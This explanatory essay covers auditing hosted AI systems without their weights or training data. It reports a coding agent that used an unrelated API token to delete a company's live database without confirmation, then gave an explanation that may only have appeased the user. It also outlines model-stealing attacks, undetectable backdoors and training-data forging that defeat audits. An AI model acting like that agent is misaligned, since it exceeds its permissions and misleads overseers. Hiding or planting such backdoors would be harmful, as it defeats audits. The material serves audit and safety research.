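# What can be concluded about an AI system without its weights or training data

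## What outsiders can see of a hosted AI system

A hosted AI model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, runs on its provider's servers. People use it through an app or a website, and programs use it through an API (application programming interface), which carries inputs to the model and outputs back. The provider keeps the weights, which are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine how it turns an input into an output. It also keeps the training records, which are the data the model learned from and the logs, code, reward signals and saved intermediate versions from its training. Outsiders must draw conclusions from other material. Users have their conversations, businesses have logs of the products they build on the model, and an auditor or a court may obtain documents or code.

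Some developers publish a good deal about how they build their models, but the public and policymakers generally have only limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy the most advanced ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed. The report acknowledges that the need to protect trade secrets sometimes justifies withholding such information.

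### How training produces the weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of simple units that pass numbers to units in the next layer, and the strength of each connection is called a weight. Training software, not an engineer, sets the weights. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. After billions or trillions of examples, the network can continue almost any text.

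The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers train a model in stages. They first collect data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which they adapt for use in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, which adjusts the weights to make outputs like the rewarded ones more likely.

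Each stage of training leaves its own records, and a habit of the finished model may come from any stage. If a coding model tends to delete files when it meets an error, the cause may be web pages from pre-training, a few thousand fine-tuning examples, or a reward for clearing errors quickly. The weights combine the effects of all the stages but do not record which stage produced which habit. A person who has the weights can run the model and measure what happens inside it, but cannot look up where a habit came from.

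### From a request to a reply

When a request arrives, software assembles one long text, called the context, and feeds it to the model. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the provider or the business that runs the product. The earlier conversation follows, along with any documents the system has fetched from a database or the web (retrieval).

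The model uses this text to calculate, layer by layer, a probability for every token that could come next. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Because of this randomness, the same text sent twice may get different replies. The weights stay the same throughout. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to tokens. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the provider chooses how much of it the user sees.

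People nearly always use AI models through a larger system, which may contain several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A filter may block an input before it reaches the model, or an output before it reaches the user. A router may send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. In an agent, the surrounding software connects the model to tools. When the model outputs text in a certain format, the software runs a search, edits a file or sends a command to another company's server, then adds the result to the context for the next step.

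An outsider sees only the combined effect of these layers. A refusal may come from the weights, from a line in the system prompt, or from a filter that blocked the question before it reached the model, and the user sees much the same message in all three cases.

### Who holds which records

How the evidence divides among the parties is clearest from an imaginary incident that Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, follow through an investigation. A financial firm deploys an assistant that runs on another company's model, and the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and stored documents, but it cannot inspect the model. The provider can test whether tampered fine-tuning data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and reaches a conclusion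 of much lower confidence. The same division holds for most hosted systems:

| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| User | Own messages, the replies, visible settings | System prompt, filters, routing, records of tool calls |
| Business that deploys the model | Its own system prompt, document store and configuration; stored inputs and outputs; records of tool calls | Weights, training records, the provider's routing and filters |
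| Public, including outside researchers | The product itself to query, published documents, news of incidents | Other people's conversations and logs, anything internal |
| Provider | Weights, training records, its own serving logs and configuration | The deploying business's other systems, and what happened there after an output arrived |

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, conclude that no single party has complete visibility, not even the provider. They say that a company's own staff have the deepest technical access, but that users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that controlled tests do not bring out.

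Some evidence is gone before anyone asks for it. Activations and the assembled context exist only for a moment, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that systems rarely save them. The provider may also update the model without notice, in which case an investigator who repeats an old query is testing a different model.

### Levels of access

Researchers describe these positions as levels of access, using terms from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines these levels. A person with black-box access can design inputs and study the resulting outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some of the activations or the probabilities behind each token. White-box access is full access to the weights, activations and gradients (which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result),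 with the freedom to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and deployed the system: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the findings of internal tests.

Outside-the-box access, meaning access to information such as training data or internal documents, can occur with or without the other kinds. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights has white-box access to it but may know almost nothing about its training data. A court might receive thousands of internal documents without ever prompting the model.

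Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for the access of a business that has the logs, prompts and tool records of its own deployment but sees nothing inside the model. Casper and colleagues would call this black-box access plus some outside-the-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also include the training data in white-box access, whereas the older definitions from Casper and colleagues separate access to the model from access to information about it. Their distinction is more useful because people often obtain one without the other.

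The 2024 paper argues from a survey of existing techniques that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow substantially more scrutiny. It did not compare auditors with different levels of access on the same task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later tested the claim in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* and found that the importance of access depended on the task. Extra queries and computing power mattered more than access for measuring fairness, but access was decisive for catching a developer who falsified the model's answers.

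Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, the lowest level, and give them little technical information. Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

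### A deleted database and six kinds of question

On 24 April 2026 Cursor, an AI coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it hit a problem with a login credential. It found an API token, a digital key that gives a program permission to act, in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The command deleted the backups and a storage volume that the live database depended on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that this took nine seconds and that no step required confirmation.

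Crane then asked the agent to explain itself. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. A Tom's Hardware article quotes the reply, and the AI Incident Database reproduces that article as *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Nearly everything public about the event comes from Crane's own post on X. Crane initially described three months of reservations as gone, but Railway later recovered the data.

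People ask six kinds of question about an AI system, and PocketOS raises one of each.

| Kind of question | The question about PocketOS |
|---|---|
| What the system did | Which commands did the agent send that afternoon, and in what order? |
| What it tends to do | How often does this agent, on meeting a credential error, delete something without asking? |
| Which model it is | Did Claude Opus 4.6, unaltered, produce the outputs, or did some other model? |
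| What it learned from | Did the training data include Railway's documentation on storage volumes? |
| Why it behaves so | What led the agent to delete the volume when it could have asked Crane? |
| Whether it could ever do a given thing | Once engineers have changed the agent, is there still any input that would make it delete a live database without approval? |

A list of the commands the agent ran that afternoon would show what it did. A tendency is a rate, and one event gives very little information about it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported a similar case that July, in which Claude Opus 5 confused a working environment with a test one and backups saved only part of the data. Two cases are still not enough to establish a rate, which would also require the number of times agents met the same trouble and left the data alone.

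Which model is running and what it was trained on are matters of fact, but the provider holds the most direct records of them. A question about causes can have several true answers. Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent, because Railway's tokens carried permissions across all environments and its backups were stored on the same volume as the data. Outsiders can examine that part of the explanation without the weights. Whether an agent could ever do something is the widest of the six questions, because it covers every possible input, including those no one has tried.

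### Evidence that supports a claim and evidence that settles it

An investigator can seldom do more than make an answer more or less likely. The rule for doing so in a consistent way is Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the claim is false)

Evidence supports a claim when it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if the claim is false. It settles the claim when it could not have turned up if the claim were false.

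The agent's own statement that it never opened Railway's documentation before the deletion is only weak evidence that this is true. A language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and Live Science notes that earlier studies found agents writing what would appease the user. Casper and colleagues also cite research in which models' accounts of their decisions tended not to match their actual reasoning. As an example with invented numbers, the agent might write such an admission 90 per cent of the time if it had skipped the documentation, and 60 per cent of the time if it had opened the page and misread it. The admission would then be 1.5 times as likely if the agent had skipped the documentation, which would move an investigator who started at even odds to a probability of 60 per cent.

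A log of every tool call in the session is far stronger evidence than the agent's own account. If the log is complete and unedited and contains no request for the documentation, the agent did not open the page, whatever it later says. A log from a party with something to lose needs separate evidence that it is complete and unedited.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four assurance levels for audits of AI companies, the lower of which rely heavily on what the company gives auditors. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. They also warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the ways people use it keep changing.

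Observed behaviour is much better evidence of what a system can do than of what it will never do. If Crane's account is right, the deletion proves that the agent, as it stood that day, could destroy a live database without approval. A thousand later trials without a deletion would make a repeat seem less likely but would not rule it out. Casper and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave.

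## What inputs and outputs can prove in principle

A run of clean trials does, however, put a limit on how often an agent is likely to delete a live database. Suppose that the agent fails on a fraction p of the requests it meets, and that a tester draws n requests at random and independently. Each request passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. If a surprise means an event with a probability of 5 per cent or less, the limit is the value of p at which

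(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000 requests. A service that answers a billion requests could fail a million times without exceeding that bound.

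| Tests, all passed | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The 95 per cent describes the method. If the true failure rate were above the bound, a tester would see no failures less than one time in twenty. This is not the probability that this particular agent is below the bound, which also depends on the odds before the test. Moving from 95 to 99 per cent confidence only raises the bound from 3/n to 4.6/n, where n is the number of tests, but halving the bound takes twice as many tests.

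The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the tester recognises every failure. If the 3,000 tests are rewordings of 30 questions, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests, which would put the bound close to one in ten. If the tester overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles. If the provider updates the model, the tester must start the count again.

### Why the bound says little about rare triggers

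The same system can have a different failure rate if real users send a different mix of requests from the tester's. If no request is more than k times as common in real use as in the test, the failure rate in real use is at most k times the rate in the test, so the bound becomes 3k/n. Suppose that requests about login errors make up 1 per cent of the test but 10 per cent of real use, and that the two mixes are otherwise alike. Then k is about 10, and the bound from 3,000 clean tests rises from one failure in 1,000 to one in 100. For a request that the tester could never have drawn, k has no limit and the test gives no bound.

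An agent could be built to delete the database whenever a request contains one particular string of twelve random letters. There are 26^12 such strings, or about 95 million billion, so ordinary requests will practically never contain the right one. The agent would pass all 3,000 tests, and the resulting bound would be correct for ordinary traffic, but anyone who knows the string could make the agent fail every time.

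### Different weights can compute the same function

If outsiders could work out a model's weights from its outputs, they could study the model directly instead of sampling its behaviour. One obstacle is that different sets of weights can compute exactly the same function, which makes them impossible to distinguish by querying the model.

Many neural networks use an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). As *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive number c. A developer can therefore multiply the weights going into a unit by c, divide the weight coming out by c, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Here are two tiny networks with one unit each:

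f(x) = 3 × ReLU(2x − 4)

g(x) = 6 × ReLU(x − 2)

Both return 18 when x is 5, and they agree for every other x. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, also changes the list of weights but not the function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats all the versions that rescaling and reordering produce as one equivalence class, and takes that class as the target to identify.

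*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) traces the question of when a network's function determines its weights, apart from such symmetries, to Sussmann's work in 1992. Sussmann found that networks larger than their function requires can be ambiguous in further ways, and gave conditions under which the smallest network for a function is unique.

For predicting what a model will do, any member of the equivalence class is as good as the original. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, therefore define success by behaviour. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

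Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S

Their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. If δ is zero, they agree to within ε on every input in S, including rare ones that random tests would miss.

### Recovering small networks from queries

An outsider who can query the small network f at any x finds that the output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises by 6 per unit of x. The position of the bend gives the ratio 4/2 inside the ReLU, and the change in slope gives the product 3 × 2. The outsider cannot tell whether the weights were 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, but either pair reproduces the function exactly.

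Carlini and colleagues extended this idea to networks with many inputs and several layers. The function a ReLU network computes is made of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend marks where one unit switches on or off. Their method finds the bends, measures how the slope changes there in each input direction, and uses this to work out the weights of the first layer. It then uses the first layer to recover the second, and so on. They recovered a network of about 100,000 weights, trained to recognise handwritten digits, with about 3 million queries in under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003, on any input.

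They knew the architecture in advance, could send any numbers as input, and received complete outputs from a network that computed in 64-bit precision. Commercial language models, by contrast, accept tokens, which an attacker cannot vary by tiny amounts, and return limited output. These models are also much larger and contain attention layers, in which the model weighs each token against the others.

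Recent work has removed some of these obstacles. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can recover the parameters of a simple attention layer exactly, with a number of queries proportional to the square of the layer's width. The learner sends very short sequences. With one token, attention has nothing to compare, so the output reveals how the layer converts a token into an output. With two tokens, the comparison reduces to a formula that the learner can invert, so each reply gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. For layers with several attention heads working in parallel, which is the usual design, the paper proves that different parameters can produce identical outputs, so exact recovery is impossible without further assumptions.

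Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered a complete transformer block, the unit that language models stack, with multi-head attention and just over a million parameters. At that size they needed fewer than 0.5 queries per parameter, because each reply is a long list of numbers. In the low-precision arithmetic common in commercial systems, the copy's outputs were within about 0.8 per cent of the original's. They recovered combined matrices that determine the block's behaviour. The separate matrices inside it can't be uniquely identified, because different matrices can give the same product, just as 3 × 2 and 6 × 1 both equal 6.

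The attacker in this result knew the architecture, could feed the block arbitrary lists of numbers, and could read its output directly. A user of a hosted model can only send text, which passes through dozens of blocks, and see the output of the last one. Nobody has recovered a full commercial language model in this way, but given the result, it is unwise to assume that complexity alone protects weights.

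### How output scores exposed the width of production models

Outsiders have recovered exact facts about commercial models when an API returned scores along with the text. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h numbers, called the hidden state, by a matrix W to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. The number h, called the hidden dimension, measures the model's width and is often larger in models with more weights. The vocabulary has far more than h tokens, but their scores can vary in only h independent ways.

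Take a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 5) |

The scores for C equal the scores for B minus those for A. Every further prompt the outsider tries will also give a list that is some combination of the first two. The rank of Q, the matrix these lists form, is the largest number of lists of which none is a combination of the others. Since Q = W × H, where H holds the hidden states, the rank of Q cannot exceed h, and with enough varied prompts it normally equals h. Here the rank is two, so the outsider has found the hidden dimension without seeing any hidden states.

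Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this to five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The API returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let users raise the score of any token. They reconstructed the full set of scores by pushing different tokens into the top five over many queries. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, which OpenAI confirmed. They also found the correct value for GPT-3.5 Turbo but agreed not to publish it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension at about 4,096.

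Carlini and colleagues then recovered the matrix W of ada and babbage for under $20, up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix that mixes its columns. They proved that some of this ambiguity always remains for models of this type. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the last layer, so nearly all of the weights remained secret.

Even the hidden dimension is certain only if the provider returns genuine scores. Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider could make a model of width 768 appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding small random components. The defence in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) also alters the scores, so that their rank no longer reveals the width. The measurement can also fall below the nominal width, because a model may not use all of it. The 2024 attack measured 757 for the small version of GPT-2, whose nominal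 width is 768.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack, and access to scores has since become less consistent. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), OpenAI returned log probabilities for up to 20 tokens with GPT-4o, none with GPT-5, and up to five with GPT-5.4 in some configurations. Google offered them for Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped offering them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic has never offered them for Claude. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists an option for up to 20 log probabilities at each position, with a warning that support differs between models.

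The restrictions protect trade secrets but also remove a way for outsiders to scrutinize models. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should consider keeping the scores available, because customers could use them to detect unannounced changes to a model.

### Undetectable backdoors

The twelve-letter trigger described above would be hard to find by chance, but a clever auditor might find it some other way. Cryptography can hide a backdoor much more effectively. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that changes a model's output when the input carries a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on sample applications, but the company may still have trained the model to approve any application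 in which a few digits of the requested amount have been changed in a secret way. The company could then sell that service to applicants.

The black-box theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" states that if one-way functions exist, then a backdoor can be planted under any training procedure so that no efficient observer can detect it by querying the model. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers have not proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes they do. An observer is "efficient" if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the cryptographic key length.

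The proof relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key. Cryptographers know how to build signatures from any one-way function. In the proof, the backdoored model gives the same output as the original on every input that does not contain a valid signature. If an auditor had an efficient method for finding an input on which the two models differ, that input would contain a valid signature, so the auditor could forge signatures. This contradicts the assumption that signatures cannot be forged without the secret key, so no such method can exist.

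The conclusion holds however ingenious the auditor is, and for any feasible number of queries. Seeing examples of triggered inputs does not help the auditor make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Even with the weights, the auditor could not find a trigger. But because this construction is not designed to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, the weights might reveal that a backdoor exists, which queries would not.

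The same paper has a narrower result for auditors who have the weights and the training data. For certain networks with a single hidden layer that starts from random numbers, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect even with this access. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. This proof needs the more specific assumption that certain problems are hard to solve, either about high-dimensional lattices or, for ReLU networks, about finding hidden patterns in random data. These backdoors are also easier to copy, because anyone who learns how one input was altered can alter any other in the same way.

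*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box concealment to any training method, including those for language models, but only if the developer obfuscates the network after training. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can make sense of its code. The result does not apply when a developer hands over ordinary weights.

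How the backdoor got into the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should trigger the backdoor. If training on those examples teaches the model the secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule this way that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defence both succeeded when the rule was learnable and both did no better than chance when it was not.

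Kaneko's result assumes a defender who has the weights and a supply of triggered inputs, and it is about reconstructing a known backdoor rather than discovering an unknown one. It also does not cover anyone who can write the weights directly. The provider of a hosted model can do this, and the provider's statements may be the ones an outside auditor most wants to check.

The theorems prove that a backdoor can be perfectly concealed, but they do not show that any commercial model contains such a backdoor. Experiments are needed to measure how often auditors find less carefully hidden behaviours.

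### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users may be able to protect themselves from a backdoor they cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses random self-reducibility, which means getting the answer to one question by asking other, random ones.

Suppose the correct answer to a question x is 7x modulo 101 (the remainder after dividing 7x by 101), and a model answers correctly except at x = 50, where it has a backdoor. A user who wants the answer for 50 picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 23, asks about 73 and 23 instead, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model returns 6 and 60. The difference is −54, which is 47 modulo 101, the right answer for 50. Each question on its own is a random number, so each has only a 1 in 101 chance of hitting the backdoor. If a model is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, this method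 fails with probability at most 2ε, whichever x the attacker chose.

The method needs only black-box access, and it works even if the user never learns whether there was a backdoor. But it depends on a known pattern in the correct answers. In the example, the answer for 73 minus the answer for 23 equals the answer for 50. Nobody knows a comparable pattern for deciding whether a coding agent should delete a storage volume.

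Another defence, from the 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues, is to add random noise to several copies of an input and average the outputs. This neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise, if correct answers change smoothly with the input. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

Even someone who has the weights may be unable to correct a model by training it further. The same paper proves that anyone can convert a network into another of similar size that gives identical outputs on every input but does not change at all under gradient descent, the standard training method. Two models may therefore behave identically today but respond quite differently to attempts to correct them, and no set of queries to the finished models could reveal that difference.

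### Why weights do not fix the training data

A provider might offer its weights, or a full series of saved versions, as proof of what it trained on. This proof also has a gap. Training software usually takes examples in small batches and changes the weights by the average of the adjustments computed for each example, so different batches with the same average change the weights in the same way.

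Suppose a model has a single weight w and learns to predict a number. For an example x, the error is (w − x)²/2 and its gradient is w − x. If w starts at 0 and each training step subtracts one tenth of the average gradient from it, one step on a batch containing 2 and 8 changes w to 0.5. A batch containing 4 and 6 gives the same result, so nobody can tell from the saved weight whether the model was trained on the number 8.

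*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) calls this forging and applies it to machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a model, for instance after a person asks a company to delete their records. If the company can find other batches that would have produced the same or nearly the same updates, it can present a training history without the disputed data that leads to the weights it already has. The paper concludes that unlearning needs a definition in terms of the procedure a company follows, which an auditor can check, and not in terms of the weights alone. *zkUnlearner* (2025) states the forger's task as a formula. Given a batch d that contains the disputed data, find a batch d′ without it such that

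‖∇L(w, d) − ∇L(w, d′)‖ < ε

The expression on the left is the distance between the updates that the two batches produce.

Later work suggests that forging is much harder for real networks than for the toy model. The forger has to match one number for each weight, so a network with a million weights requires matching a million numbers at once, using examples that look like genuine data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) proves that exact forging is impossible for fully connected networks and batches of one example, because no two different examples produce the same gradient. The same is true of the toy model, where an update from a single example reveals x. The proof does not cover the much larger batches that developers usually train on.

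*The Measure of Deception* (2025) studies approximate forging, in which a data point is replaced with another that produces nearly the same update. It derives upper limits showing that only a small share of possible data points would work as replacements, so a forger who tries them at random will rarely succeed. The analysis covers a single replacement in a single step, which leaves open whether a forger could let the weights drift from the recorded path and bring them back later. *zkUnlearner*, which uses cryptographic proofs to verify unlearning, proposes defences against two known forging methods.

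An auditor who has the saved weights, the code and the claimed data can detect many false training records. If rerunning a step gives a result that differs from the saved one by more than rounding error, the record is wrong. A match is good evidence for the record, and better evidence if the company committed to the order of its data before training, because it then could not search for substitute data that would also match. An outsider who has only the model's outputs cannot run this check and has to look for statistical signs that a particular text was in the training data.

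## Experiments comparing auditors with and without weights

Auditors who have a model's weights can do more than auditors who don't. To measure how much more they find, researchers can deliberately plant a habit or fault in a model, then ask an auditor who does not know about it to find it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the audit and repeat it with a different level of access. In most recent experiments the auditor is an AI model, which can start the same audit afresh many times, whereas human auditors cannot forget an answer they have learned.

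### Small networks trained on simulated patients

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, could identify what small neural networks do by reading their weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked whether access to the weights mattered or the ability to run calculations was enough.

Liu and Yang trained small networks to predict whether a patient with a certain type of brain haemorrhage would die within a month. They simulated the patients, so they knew exactly which relationships the data contained. Most of the networks had 20 inputs: ten clinical facts, such as age and high blood pressure, and ten invented laboratory values, whose effects could not be guessed from medical knowledge. In some networks, the risk of death rose once a particular laboratory value passed 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. In others, it rose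 only when two laboratory values were both high. Liu and Yang used the remaining networks, which had no planted relationship, to measure how often the auditor raised a false alarm.

GPT-6 Astra did the audits by writing code, which it ran in a tool called a calculator. In the white-box version, the code could use the network's weights and a function that returned the network's predictions. In the black-box version, it could use only the prediction function. The auditor had to write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions as closely as possible. Liu and Yang counted a planted relationship as recovered if the formula contained it with the right direction and at least half its strength in the network.

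The auditor recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, 27 with the weights and 12 without, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without one. Its estimates were no less accurate without the weights. The relationship's strength in the formula was 97 to 110 per cent of its strength in the network when the auditor lacked the weights, and 85 to 111 per cent when it had them.

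A second task was closer to a real audit. Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, as could happen if families take dying patients home. The auditor had to find any group whose predicted risk did not fit its other characteristics. It found the right group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without, and placed the age boundary correctly. On a matching network trained on accurate records, it raised a false alarm in one of the three runs with the weights and in none of the three without.

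The weights were much less useful without the calculator. With the weights in its prompt but no tools, the auditor recovered every relationship in networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found the relationship between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. It could not carry out the arithmetic it had planned, so it described how the network behaves near one typical patient and assumed the pattern held for every patient.

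The experiment had only a few runs per condition, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either kind of access. For example, six successes in six runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61 per cent.

### Models of real stroke patients

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) then tested query-only audits on models trained on real data. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s and recorded 25 clinical facts about each on entry. Liu and Yang trained eight models on this data, using four common methods to predict two outcomes. They made three flawed copies of each model. One copy predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients, one reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke began.

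GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times through a tool that returned only predictions. It was not told which models had flaws. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models. The three runs on each model always gave the same result, so it found 23 of the 24 flaws, missing only the weakest of the reversed risk factors.

A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. They knew which three types of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors, so its result does not show that it is the better auditor in general. The language model's instructions also named the three types, so neither result shows how well an auditor would do with an unfamiliar type.

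The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655, or 60 per cent, failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. The main threshold in that test was an average effect of 0.25 in log-odds, which means a change of about 28 per cent in the odds of the outcome. They looked into the failures afterwards:

| What the program found on checking the failed reports | Reports |
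|---|---|
| The effect was real but smaller than the threshold | 412 |
| The effect was real for at least 5 per cent of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| The program did not find the effect | 164 |

Only 15 per cent of all checkable reports described something that the program could not find in the model at all. Most of the others described small steps in models whose predictions naturally change in steps.

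The long lists make it hard to clear a sound model. On the eight models without a planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. Even if every audit of a flawed model lists a problem, a flawed model is only 24/21, or 1.14, times as likely as a clean one to produce such a list, so listing a problem is almost no evidence of a flaw. The order of the list is more informative, because the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. On clean models, the first problem passed the check in only six runs. The check needs only the model's predictions, so an outsider can settle most such cases with further queries.

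Liu and Yang supplied the weights for only two of the models, both clean neural networks. The auditor's formulas accounted for 95.1 per cent of the variation in those networks' predictions with the weights and 94.7 per cent without them.

### Why queries work well when there are few inputs

The stroke models have 25 inputs, most of which are yes-or-no facts. An auditor can test each one by changing it and holding the others fixed. There are only 300 pairs of inputs and 2,300 groups of three, so a computer can test them all quickly. Each query returns an exact number, and the same patient always gets the same prediction.

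The planted flaws were also easy to encounter in random tests, because each under-predicted subgroup contained at least 6 per cent of the patients. An auditor who tests 100 patients at random has at most a 0.94^100, or about 0.2 per cent, chance of missing such a subgroup entirely. An auditor who can sample a network's outputs this thoroughly would learn little more about its behaviour from the weights.

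A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^100 possible twenty-token prompts. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of these, and someone also has to judge whether each reply is evidence of anything.

An auditor can miss a flaw that depends on a rare trigger, even in a small network. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, planted flaws in networks that decide whether a physicist should review a radiotherapy planning request. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the weights without any tools and named the flaw in 16 of 18 networks, including all 15 that ignored a safety rule or applied it at the wrong threshold. In a separate test with at most 150 queries and no weights, Claude found the same types of flaw in all five networks it tried, and took less time than it had when reading the weights.

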